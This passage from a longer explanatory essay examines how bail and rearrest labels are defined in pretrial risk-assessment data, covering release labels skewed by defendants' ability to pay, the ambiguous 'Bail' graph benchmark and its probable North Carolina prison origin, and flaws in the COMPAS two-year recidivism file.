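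Race can also carry information about wealth, because Black and white defendants differ in income. The tools generally leave race out, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that ZIP code correlates with ethnicity, and that age correlates with race in American criminal data because Black defendants tend to be younger. Removing the obvious stand-ins as well may not work. Weerts and colleagues argue that learning algorithms are designed to find relationships between features and the label, so they will probably find the same relationship through subtler features, and that deleting features can make the model less accurate. The effect of removing group membership from the features is also hard to predict. Rambachan and Roth show that when the remaining features identify the group only imperfectly, more prejudice in the training decisions can sometimes move the gap between groups in the opposite direction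 from the usual one.

Adding more records of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. The estimated gap of 20 points would have a margin of error of about 10 points with 100 defendants in each group, and about 1 point with 10,000. The larger sample would give the developer more confidence in a difference in risk that doesn't exist.

Adding records about the disadvantaged group can make a model worse. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which even fairly weak label bias could make it better to omit that group from the training data. Label bias did the most harm in datasets whose features were strong proxies for group membership. The invented example suggests a reason. A model trained only on better-off defendants would learn 0.2 × *b(x)* and apply it to everybody, so it would rank all 2,000 people in the order that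 the judges' decisions imply. Adding poor defendants to the training data lets the model learn that their features go with staying in jail.

### The value of judges' private information

There is still a reasonable case for training on judges' decisions, because judges see and hear things that no dataset records. If they use that information well, their decisions reflect knowledge about risk that a developer could not get elsewhere, which may justify accepting some distortion from defendants' wealth.

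Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate a judge's prediction into three parts: recorded facts, such as age and charges; informative details missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse; and noise, such as the judge's fatigue. The defence holds only if the unrecorded details outweigh the noise.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested this with bail cases from New York City. An algorithm trained on whether released defendants missed court could have reduced missed appearances by an estimated 24.7% while releasing as many people as the judges did. Because the judges may have known that some of the people they jailed were riskier than their records suggested, the researchers repeated the calculation on the extreme assumption that the most lenient judges never jailed anybody unnecessarily. More than half of the improvement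 remained. They also found that the people whom lenient judges released behaved no better than others with similar records, which suggests that those judges were not unusually good at reading defendants.

A more direct test comes from a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared how much misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, resulted from each judge's decisions and from the algorithm's. It compared them at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse merely for being lenient. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate how the people each judge jailed would have behaved if released. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly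 70% could have done better by flipping a coin. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, so useful private information does exist. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also set money bail more often, and their results were worse among defendants released on it. This counts against the defence of release as a label, because it suggests that the cases in which payment decides the label tend to come from the judges whose decisions are least useful for training a model.

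Even a good judge's private information mostly fails to reach the model. Suppose a judge detains a man because he seems to be in a mental health crisis. The label records the detention but the features don't record the crisis, so the model can only link the decision to recorded facts such as the man's age, charge or address. When it later scores somebody else in a crisis, it can't take the crisis into account. The judge's observation can improve the score only indirectly, if crises are more common among people with certain records. Angelova and colleagues found that the best judges clearly outperformed a model trained to predict those judges' release decisions from recorded facts.

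For the weaker judges the result was the reverse, and the model of their decisions did better than they did. This is the best evidence for the defence, because it means imitating a judge can improve on the judge. The model probably does better because it averages over many cases, which removes some of the noise in their decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* also suggests that judges treat noise as information, based on an algorithm trained on judges' decisions rather than defendants' behaviour.

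However, averaging doesn't remove the effect of money, because inability to pay is systematic, not random. Even perfect judgement wouldn't remove it. If the judges in the invented example set bail for all 200 people in each group who would reoffend, and for nobody else, 140 poor defendants and 40 better-off ones would stay in jail. The label would still imply a risk of 14% for one group and 4% for the other, and 160 of the 200 better-off reoffenders would enter the training data as examples of low risk. A developer who wants to use the judges' knowledge would do better to train on whether they set bail, which payment does not affect.

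### When a release label does little harm

If everyone with bail is equally likely to pay it, money does not affect how the model ranks defendants. The formula becomes *b(x)* multiplied by a constant, which lowers every score by the same proportion. The ranking is also unaffected if payment depends on wealth but none of the model's features are related to wealth, because the model then applies the average rate of non-payment to everyone. Features such as employment or address make that condition hard to meet, and a developer without data on wealth cannot easily check it.

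Abolishing money bail, as Illinois did, removes payment from the label entirely. Requiring affordable bail should remove the effect of wealth, but only if magistrates find out how much each defendant can raise. In Allegheny County, according to Williams and Kolter, magistrates are supposed to investigate a defendant's finances and set only a reasonable sum.

In all these cases, the label still records what judges decided rather than who reoffended. A model trained on it would avoid one large error, but it would reproduce the judges' mistakes and still mix their predictions of flight with their predictions of crime.

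Release is a suitable label when the goal is to predict release itself. A county forecasting how many jail beds it will use should predict who stays in jail, and its model should learn how wealth affects release. A charity that pays people's bail might use the same prediction to find defendants who need its help.

Researchers who want to understand judges can also use court decisions as labels. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, did so with 22,361 cases from Harris County, Texas, in which 21 magistrates had decided whether to grant a personal bond, which requires no payment up front. They fitted small decision trees to each magistrate's rulings, using features such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations. The trees matched between 75% and 100% of a magistrate's decisions. (This leaves out the cases that no good tree could explain, and a rule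 that always predicted "no personal bond" would have been right 82.5% of the time overall.)

The share of unexplained cases ranged from 2% to 33%, depending on the magistrate. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these cases and traced each one to an error in the data, charges outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the data lacked. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

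These findings are about magistrates, so a label that records the magistrate's own decision suits them. If the researchers had used release instead, a magistrate with wealthier defendants would have looked more lenient than a colleague who set the same bail.

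## Bail labels in machine-learning benchmarks

Researchers usually test fairness methods on public datasets from earlier papers so that readers can compare results. In criminal justice, the usual dataset is COMPAS. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) introduced another common one, called "Recidivism" or "Bail". Published descriptions of its label contradict each other. The class names, "bail" and "no bail", suggest that the label records release on bail, but the records may come from people leaving prison, not from people awaiting trial.

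### The recidivism graph

The dataset covers 18,876 people, each with 18 features from criminal records, demographics and other details. Race is the sensitive attribute, the one a fair model's predictions should not depend on. The dataset is a graph in which Agarwal and colleagues linked two people if the similarity between their features reached 60% of the maximum. The 321,308 links, about 34 per person, do not represent friendships or shared arrests.

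A graph neural network predicts a person's label from his own features and those of the people linked to him. In each layer, the network multiplies the person's numbers by one set of learned weights and the sum of his neighbours' numbers by another. It then adds the results and applies a non-linear function to the total. A final step turns the output into a probability. If Reed were in the data, his prediction would depend partly on the features of a few dozen people with similar ages and records.

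NIFTY, the method Agarwal and colleagues proposed, trains such a network to represent a person in nearly the same way when his recorded race is flipped or his other data are changed slightly at random. In their test on the recidivism graph, flipping race changed a standard network's prediction for 9.0% of people, and NIFTY cut this to 0.8%. NIFTY also lowered the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 77.5 to 69.2.

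### Conflicting descriptions of the label

Agarwal and colleagues introduce the data as concerning whether a defendant should be released on bail. In their main description, "bail" means that the defendant is unlikely to commit a violent crime if released, and "no bail" means that the defendant is likely to commit one. In an appendix, the task is to predict who is more likely to commit "a violent or nonviolent crime", which seems to mean any crime. A table lists the labels only as "bail vs. no bail", which most readers would take for a court's decision.

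They also write that all 18,876 people had been released on bail. If that is true and the label records release, everybody should have the same label. But *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists 7,104 people with label 1 and 11,772 with label 0. So either the label records something other than release, or not everybody had been released.

Even if the label is read as a forecast of crime, its meaning is unclear. A court file has no entry for whether somebody is "likely" to offend, but it might contain a judge's opinion, a later arrest or a later conviction. Agarwal and colleagues do not specify which of these the label represents.

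Later papers also describe the label inconsistently. In *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023) and *Fair Graph Neural Network with Supervised Contrastive Regularization* (2024), the task is to predict whether a defendant is on bail, although both describe everybody in the data as having been released on bail or granted it. *Migrate Demographic Group For Fair GNNs* (2023) has the same contradiction. *FairMILE* (2022) refers only to "bail outcomes", while *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) repeats the wording about violent or nonviolent crime. *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives the label as a bail decision in a table and as the likelihood of violent crime in the text. *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) uses the graph "to predict bail decision" for defendants who had all been released on bail.

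*BeMap* (2023) reverses the original meaning, using "bail" for defendants who are likely to commit a crime if released and "no bail" for those who are not. A reader who combined results from the two papers could mistake defendants a model classified as low-risk for those it classified as high-risk.

The direction of the label also determines which racial group looks riskier. Label 1 applies to 41% of one group and 34% of the other, so the first group looks riskier if the label stands for danger and less risky if it stands for safety.

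Equal opportunity, one of the fairness tests that Agarwal and colleagues report, also depends on which outcome is labelled 1. It compares how often the model correctly identifies people with label 1 in each group. If label 1 means "reoffended", a model passes when it identifies the same share of reoffenders in both groups, whereas if it means "safe", the model must identify the same share of harmless people. A model could pass the first test and fail the second by catching half of the reoffenders in each group while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless people in one group and 20% in the other.

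Two of the other measures used to evaluate NIFTY don't use the label: the share of predictions that change when race is flipped, and statistical parity, also called demographic parity. NIFTY's improvements on these measures therefore hold whatever the label means, but they don't show whether the predictions are right.

### A possible origin in North Carolina prisons

Agarwal and colleagues describe the records as bail outcomes from several state courts between 1990 and 2009. They cite a 2015 article by Jordan and Freiburger about race and the type and length of sentences. Courts decide bail before trial, so an article about sentences imposed after conviction does not explain what the label records.

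An older dataset fits some of the details better. *Predicting Recidivism in North Carolina, 1978 and 1980* (Schmidt and Witte, 1988) documents records of people released from the state's prisons in two twelve-month periods. The two files contain 9,327 and 9,549 people, exactly 18,876 in total. Schmidt and Witte reached that total only after deleting 130 defective records from each file, so a chance match seems unlikely. Each file has 19 variables, which would leave 18 features if one served as the label.

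*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) provides a further clue. It studies advice to people whom a model has rated unfavourably, and shares an author, Lakkaraju, with the NIFTY paper. Its data, described as proprietary, come from 1978 and 1980 and have a target "corresponding to bail decisions". The table compares the three descriptions.

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Rawal and colleagues | Schmidt and Witte |
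|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 18,876 | 8,395 and 8,595 | 9,327 and 9,549 |
| Period | 1990–2009 | 1978 and 1980 | Releases in 1977–78 and 1979–80 |
| Population | Defendants released on bail | Not specified | People released from prison |
| Outcome | "Bail vs. no bail" | "Bail decisions" | Return to a North Carolina prison |

Rawal and colleagues reserved 10% of each dataset for checking their models. Subtracting a tenth, rounded down, from 9,327 and 9,549 leaves 8,395 and 8,595, which match their figures exactly. The years also match, so their data almost certainly came from the same source.

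Several of their models also reached 99% or 100% accuracy, which would be extraordinary for predictions of either judges' decisions or future crimes. A possible explanation is that the North Carolina files include a variable, TIME, that gives the number of months until a person returned to prison. For people who did not return, the value is meaningless and usually zero, so a model given this column can often tell from it whether a person returned.

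The evidence about the recidivism graph itself is weaker. Its size and number of columns match the North Carolina files, but its stated period and source do not. Other documents do little to establish where the data came from. *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) cites Schmidt and Witte's 1988 work as the source of bail outcomes from two state courts between 1990 and 2009, but that work predates the outcomes. Harvard University's catalogue entry *Bail decisions dataset* (2024) also describes 18,876 defendants but places them in "an anonymous county".

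The data's origin remains unresolved, with North Carolina as the leading candidate. Comparing column names would probably settle it, because Agarwal and colleagues distribute their data with their code, and the North Carolina codebook uses distinctive names such as ALCHY, JUNKY, TSERVD and RECID.

If the records come from North Carolina, the label is probably RECID, which marks whether a person returned to a prison in that state during the follow-up period of roughly four to seven years. About 38% of people have label 1, which would be unremarkable for that outcome but very high for violent crime by people awaiting trial.

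The dataset would then not contain a release label at all. Nobody's label would depend on paying bail, so the main problem with such labels would be absent. There would be other problems instead:

- The label would miss anyone who went to prison in another state, and people released in the earlier period would have had about two years longer to return.
- TIME would have to be among the 18 features, since a file with 19 columns has no room to leave it out.
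- About 45% of the records lack at least one piece of information. For these people, the codebook warns, the entries on alcohol and hard drugs read zero but mean nothing.
- The "white" group would include Native Americans, Hispanics and everybody else who was not Black.

### Simple models without the graph

The links in the graph are also open to question, whatever the label means. Qian and colleagues compared several graph methods with a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network that uses only each person's own features. They tuned all the models and used the same rule for when to stop training. In the table, the parity gap is the difference between racial groups in how often the model predicts label 1, and the opportunity gap is the difference in how often it correctly identifies people who have that label.

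| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, no graph | 88.1% | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Standard graph network | 84.5% | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| FairGNN, a fairness method | 84.5% | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| NIFTY | 77.7% | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The simple model was the most accurate and had by far the smallest parity gap, although nobody had designed it for fairness. Qian and colleagues write that it beat the fairness methods on every measure, but this slightly overstates the result because the opportunity gaps are practically the same. For comparison, always guessing label 0 would be right 62% of the time.

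Their explanation is that the links repeat what the features already contain. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* makes the same point. If a model already knows Reed's age and record, it learns little from the fact that his neighbours have similar ages and records. The links do carry some information: about 78% of them join people with the same label, compared with 53% if they were random. But the simple model can get that information directly from the features. (Qian and colleagues count 311,870 links, which is fewer than the original figure by exactly half the number of people. The original count may have included a link from each person to himself.)

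The result is also some evidence against the North Carolina theory of the records' origin. Rawal and colleagues' neural networks reached about 99% accuracy, while this one reached only 88%, which would be odd if both teams used the same records. Differences in training might explain the gap.

Qian and colleagues tried to repair the graph by removing 40,000 links between people of different races who both had label 0, and adding 39,000 between people who shared both race and label. The standard graph network's accuracy rose to 92.2%, higher than the simple model's. However, these changes require knowing people's labels, so a court couldn't make them for a new defendant, and some of the gain in accuracy must come from using the labels to edit the graph. Qian and colleagues also kept the label as "bail/no bail", without explaining it further.

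### Reuse of benchmarks

The meaning of the bail label matters little for the narrowest claims about methods, such as how often predictions change when the race entry does. A researcher might say the same about testing whether one algorithm loses less accuracy than another in narrowing a gap, since the test needs only columns of numbers. Claims about justice do depend on the label's meaning, because they depend on which mistakes harm people. Agarwal and colleagues present the graph as an example of critical decisions in criminal justice, and many later papers choose it for similar reasons.

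In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao, Zhou and colleagues focus on datasets used for pretrial risk assessment, particularly COMPAS. They argue that researchers who simply repeat earlier experiments on such data can adopt value judgements without examining them. They add that people who process data before a computer scientist receives it have often already made difficult ethical choices, such as whether to count old convictions for acts that are no longer crimes. Some researchers even add artificial errors to the labels to test their methods, assuming that the recorded labels were correct.

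The recidivism graph is easy to reuse without reading where its data came from. Zitnik Lab's project page, *Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, repeats the claim that "bail" means a defendant is unlikely to commit a violent crime. A software library listed on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, includes "Bail" among 26 ready-made graph datasets. A user can load a dataset's links, features, labels and sensitive attribute in a few lines of code.

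The usual wording implies that "bail" is the good outcome. That would be reasonable if bail meant going home, but many defendants who are granted bail cannot pay it. In the previous section's invented example, all 2,000 defendants were either released or granted bail, so a test for equal rates of "bail granted" would find no difference between better-off and poorer defendants, although 200 more of the better-off went free.

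### Datasets that predict the court's decision

A bail label causes much less confusion when researchers present it as a court's decision, as the Indian Bail Prediction System (2025) and the study of Harris County magistrates by Manchanda and colleagues do. "Bail" then means that the court granted it, and anyone can check a prediction against the ruling.

A model trained on bail decisions can support claims about courts. A defence lawyer could use it to estimate how likely a bail application is to succeed, and a researcher could use it to look for similar cases in which courts ruled differently. It can also show which recorded facts are associated with refusals, but not whether those facts caused them, since a judge may have reacted to something missing from the file.

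A model's accuracy at predicting bail decisions does not support claims about defendants' future conduct. If the model predicts bail and the court refuses it, the model's error does not show whether the applicant was dangerous. A correct prediction does not make the ruling a good one either. If courts routinely refuse bail to people without a fixed address, an accurate model will predict refusal for them, whether or not they would have returned for trial.

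When a court requires payment or a guarantor for the bail amount, predicting that it will grant bail is also not the same as predicting that the defendant will be released.

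## What the COMPAS dataset records

The ground truth in the COMPAS dataset (the outcome that counts as correct when somebody tests a model) is rearrest within two years. Bail is easy to mistake for the label because courts use COMPAS scores when they decide on bail. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reports, for example, that the scores help to set bond amounts in Fort Lauderdale, Florida. Bail affects the data less directly, mainly through the dates on which people left jail.

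### How the journalists built the file

Angwin and colleagues wanted to compare COMPAS scores with what defendants did later. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they made a public records request to the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and received the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and 1 to 4 are labeled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

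To find out what happened next, the team downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, and added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state. They matched the records by name and date of birth. When they checked a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% contained errors.

The two-year file that researchers usually use includes only 7,214 of the 11,757 people. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had left out the 756 people with the highest ID numbers, for no clear reason. They also removed 670 people for whom they could not find the necessary case records, which left 10,331.

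*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles and found 81 uses of COMPAS, second only to Adult, a census dataset for predicting income. Researchers still use the COMPAS file, and *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version with 11,001 people, which is 11,757 minus the 756 whom the journalists left out.

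### The two-year label

Northpointe states in its user guide that the score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment, and ProPublica based its definition of recidivism on this. In the data, recidivism means a new criminal offence that led to a jail booking. ProPublica did not count traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal rules, arrests for missing court, or later charges for crimes committed before the assessment.

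Suppose Reed gets a COMPAS score after his arrest for stealing the tools. If the police arrest him for missing a hearing, his label stays at 0. If they book him for shoplifting eight months later, it becomes 1, whether or not a court convicts him.

A label of 0 means only that the journalists found no such arrest in the records they searched. The *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* notes that the charges come only from Broward County, so an arrest in neighbouring Miami-Dade would not count. People who moved away or died could also look the same in the data as people who did not reoffend.

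The file has no release label. Fabris and colleagues note that it does not clearly indicate whether a defendant was in jail or free before trial. To train a model to predict release, a researcher would have to infer it from the jail dates.

### Traces of bail

The COMPAS dataset lists when each defendant entered and left jail. If one man pays his bail and another with the same charge and record cannot, the difference between their jail dates reflects money. For other defendants, a difference may reflect the seriousness of the charge or a short jail sentence, and the dates alone do not show which.

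Some researchers include defendants' time in jail in their models. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) includes days spent in jail among its eight features, and a version of the data documented by the R Project supplies the entry and exit dates. These features can bring information about a defendant's wealth into a model even though its label is rearrest. Barenstein found that 69% of defendants completed the COMPAS survey on the day they entered jail or the day after, so a court using a prediction at that point would not yet know how long the defendant would stay.

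Two other columns, "event" and "end", reveal much more. *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* (2021) reports that these two columns alone predicted the label with 93% accuracy. The paper suggests that "event" refers to a crime in an earlier period, because the file does not define it. A likelier explanation is that both columns come from ProPublica's separate analysis of time to rearrest, which followed each person until a new offence or 1 April 2016. "Event" would then mark the new offence itself, and the model would simply be reading the answer. (The column TIME in the North Carolina prison data could cause the same problem.)

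Bail also affects how much time a defendant has to get rearrested. People in the data spent an average of 623 days out of custody, with a standard deviation of 329 days. The two-year period starts at the assessment, so people in custody have less opportunity to reoffend, as the *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* warns. If a man spends ten months in jail because he can't pay bail, and the police rearrest him 25 months after his assessment, his label is 0 even though he had been free for only 15 months by then.

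### The dispute over error rates

ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, and compared these predictions with the two-year label.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the file | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
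| Rearrested, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

Angwin and colleagues concluded from the third and fourth rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied with figures like those in the last row. A medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants, so the scores met predictive parity.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both sides could be right about the numbers. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group with a rearrest. Let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of those people whom the score fails to flag. Correct flags then make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flags that are correct, so that there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people without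 a rearrest gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in both groups 60% of flags are correct (the PPV) and the score misses 35% of rearrests. The false positive rate must then be 45% in a group with a base rate of 51%, and 28% in a group with a base rate of 39%. So if the base rates differ and PPV is the same, the two groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the predictions are perfect or the score flags nobody.

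Developers can choose which of these measures to equalise, but their choice may make other errors more common. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while holding PPV at the white figure of 59%, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. In some cases it may be better to let PPV differ somewhat between groups, for example by using different cutoffs for a high score.

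The formula does not make the unequal errors harmless. If courts impose harsher terms on people with high scores, more Black than white defendants who would not have been rearrested will face those terms. Differences in recorded histories do not fully explain the gap. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the level of the charge.

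Angwin and colleagues and Northpointe both treated rearrest as equivalent to reoffending. Angwin and colleagues open with Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old who got a high score after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter. The article reports that she had no new charges two years later, but a caption reads "She did not reoffend." Northpointe defended COMPAS with figures on how often a recorded arrest followed a high score.

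Chouldechova acknowledges that the outcome of interest is reoffending and that the findings may mislead if the police catch offenders at different rates across groups. Suppose that 296 of the 1,488 white defendants without a rearrest had in fact reoffended, and that the score had flagged them as often as the rest of the 1,488. The white base rate would then be 51%, the same as the Black one. False positive rates would stay at 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white ones, but the formula would no longer make a gap unavoidable. Medium and high scores would be correct for 67% of the white defendants who received them and 63% of the Black ones, reversing the order in Northpointe's comparison. Nobody knows how many such people there were, and the number cannot be worked out from the file.

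### An uneven cutoff in the two-year file

Barenstein found another fault in the two-year file by plotting the dates of the assessments. The journalists collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 had been observed for less than two years and should not have been in the file. The file nevertheless includes 998 people assessed after that date, all of whom had been rearrested.

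The cause was the rule for including people. The journalists kept a person if they could observe him for two years or if he was rearrested within two years. Suppose the county assessed two men in October 2014, and the police rearrested only one of them, that December. The journalists would have kept him and dropped the other man, whom they could observe for only 18 months.

Barenstein removed all 998 people and recalculated the results.

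| | Original file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Rearrested within two years | 3,251 | 2,253 |
| Two-year rearrest rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Rearrested, among those scored medium or high | 61% | 52% |
| Not rearrested, among those scored low | 69% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Share of all predictions that were correct | 65.4% | 65.8% |

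The false positive rate does not change because it depends only on people without a rearrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate barely changes because 62% of the 998 scored medium or high, compared with 63% of the other people with a rearrest. The rearrest rate and the two measures below it change because they depend on how many people in the file had a rearrest.

ProPublica's main finding therefore holds, since the false positive rates are still 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white ones. Northpointe's case becomes slightly weaker. Among defendants with medium or high scores, the share who were rearrested falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white ones, so the gap grows from about 4 percentage points to 6. The base rates fall to 43% and 30% but still differ, so Chouldechova's result still applies. Northpointe had used the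 faulty data in its reply without noticing the mistake.

A model trained on the original file overestimates everyone's risk, but the ranking of defendants by risk should change much less.

The correction leaves a smaller unevenness, which bail can contribute to. According to D-Lab's *Bias in the Data*, people without a rearrest stayed in the file only if they had spent at least two years outside a correctional facility. For example, two men might be assessed on 1 March 2014 and have no rearrest by 1 April 2016. One pays his bail at once, has 25 months of freedom and stays in the file. The other can't pay and spends two months in jail, so he has only 23 months of freedom and is dropped. He would have stayed in the file if the police had rearrested him.

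The effect on the overall rate seems tiny. Barenstein tried a cutoff of 15 January 2014, before which most people without a rearrest had spent two years at liberty, and got a rate of 36.3% instead of 36.2%. The effect on poor defendants could be larger, but the dataset doesn't record which defendants were poor.

### Arrests after the case has closed

A two-year follow-up is also a poor match for a bail judge's decision. Bao and colleagues point out that many cases end well before two years have passed, and that an arrest after a case ends is not a pretrial arrest. If Reed's case closes after five months and the police arrest him in the eighteenth month, his label is 1. But the judge needed to predict only whether he would be arrested before his case closed, and he was not. The later arrest would call for a new assessment.

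The two-year period fits Northpointe's description of the score, so the dataset allows a reasonable test of the company's claim. The data are less useful for showing whether the scores help judges decide whom to release before trial.

Bao and colleagues also list the unequal follow-up that Barenstein found, but they describe it as a longer timeframe for people with a rearrest, which could be misread. The journalists accepted a longer range of assessment dates for these people, and the 998 additional people were observed for less time than everyone else.

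Another concern is that Bao and colleagues could not tell exactly how the journalists had handled people who spent time in custody. If high scorers were more likely to be in jail, and the journalists removed some of them for that reason, the remaining scores would cover a narrower range. COMPAS might then look better or worse at separating risky from safe defendants than it really is.

### Racial differences in time to rearrest

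A yes-or-no label records an arrest after a week and one after 23 months as the same outcome. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) instead uses the COMPAS data to study how long people went without a rearrest. It examines whether risk scores could account for racial differences in recidivism or whether other circumstances also played a part.

The researchers used a log-rank test to compare Black and white defendants within the low, medium and high score groups. The test compares the number of rearrests in each racial group over time with the number expected if both groups had the same rate. Some people returned to custody for something other than a new crime, such as a breach of probation, so nobody could observe whether or when they would otherwise have been rearrested. The researchers counted these people as free of rearrest until they returned to custody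 and stopped following them at that point.

Han and colleagues found no significant racial difference in the medium and high groups. In the low group, the two races looked similar at first, but the difference became significant after about seven months, with Black defendants rearrested sooner. They suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and social support may add up over time, but acknowledge that they could not test this because the data do not include socioeconomic conditions.

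The racial difference among low scorers is plausible, since ProPublica's analysis showed much the same pattern in 2016. Its model implies that Black defendants' rearrest rate was about 32% higher than white defendants' in the low group, but only 11% higher in the medium group and 9% higher in the high group. Han and colleagues add that the difference began at seven months, but it may have begun earlier. Few rearrests occur in the first weeks, so a test could easily miss a gap that existed from the start.

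The test also cannot separate the effects of poverty from two other possible explanations. Black defendants in the low group may have had somewhat higher scores than white defendants in it, because the group includes every score from 1 to 4, and white defendants' scores were concentrated towards the bottom of the scale while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly. More intensive policing of Black neighbourhoods could also produce earlier rearrests without any difference in behaviour.

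### What the file can show about socioeconomic status

The COMPAS dataset records each defendant's age, sex, race, charges, jail and prison history, COMPAS scores and rearrests. It has no columns for income, employment, education, housing or how much bail the defendant had to pay. Researchers can use it to compare recorded rearrest rates or COMPAS errors by race, sex or age, but they would need other data to find out whether COMPAS wrongly rates poor defendants as high-risk more often than better-off ones.

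The scores may contain some information about wealth. The COMPAS survey has more than 130 questions, according to Barenstein, and Bao and colleagues quote one about whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighbourhood. But the file contains only the scores, not the answers. Two defendants with a score of 6 may have answered very differently, and a researcher cannot work out how much of either score came from their circumstances.

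Race is a poor substitute for the missing information, because a racial gap in errors could come from policing, criminal records or the survey. Days in jail are not much better, for the reasons already given.

The file includes defendants' names, so somebody could try to look up the missing bail amounts in court records. However, Fabris and colleagues warn that the names also make it trivial to identify the people in the data.

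## Outcomes that are seen only for released people

A release order determines whether anyone can find out if a defendant would reoffend, though the order itself cannot show whether he would. If he is released before trial, the court learns whether he comes back and the police may arrest him again, but nobody can see what he would have done outside if he stays in jail. Rearrests and missed court dates before trial are therefore selective labels, because they exist only for people who were released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem its usual name and used bail as an example.

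### The outcome if released

Statisticians write Y(1) for what a defendant would do if released. Here it is 1 if he would commit misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial, and 0 if he wouldn't. Every defendant has a Y(1), including those in jail. Let D be 1 for defendants who are released and 0 for those who stay in jail, and let Y be the misconduct on record. Y equals Y(1) for released defendants but is always 0 for jailed ones, which a careless developer could mistake for good behaviour.

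The judge in Reed's case needs to know P(Y(1) = 1 | *x*), the share of people with his recorded facts *x* who would commit misconduct if the court released all of them. A model trained on released defendants learns P(Y = 1 | D = 1, *x*) instead. The two are related as follows:

P(Y(1) = 1 | *x*) = P(D = 1 | *x*) × P(Y = 1 | D = 1, *x*) + P(D = 0 | *x*) × P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 0, *x*)

The data contain everything in this formula except the last factor, the misconduct rate that jailed defendants would have had if released. Suppose 70 of 100 men with Reed's record were released and 14 of those 70 committed misconduct. The model learns a rate of 20%. The true rate for all 100 could be as low as 14%, if none of the 30 jailed men would have committed misconduct, or as high as 44%, if all of them would have. More records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

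### What judges see and what defendants can pay

The figure of 20% is correct if the 30 jailed men resemble the 70 who were released, but they may not, because judges notice things that aren't in the data. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper, but 50 have a relative in the courtroom. Of those 50, 10% would miss a hearing, compared with 40% of the others, so the rate for all 100 is 25%. The judge releases everyone with a relative present and 10 of the others. Among these 60 people, 5 + 4 = 9 miss a hearing, or 15%. A court that relied on this figure and released all 100 would expect 15 people to miss a hearing, but 25 would.

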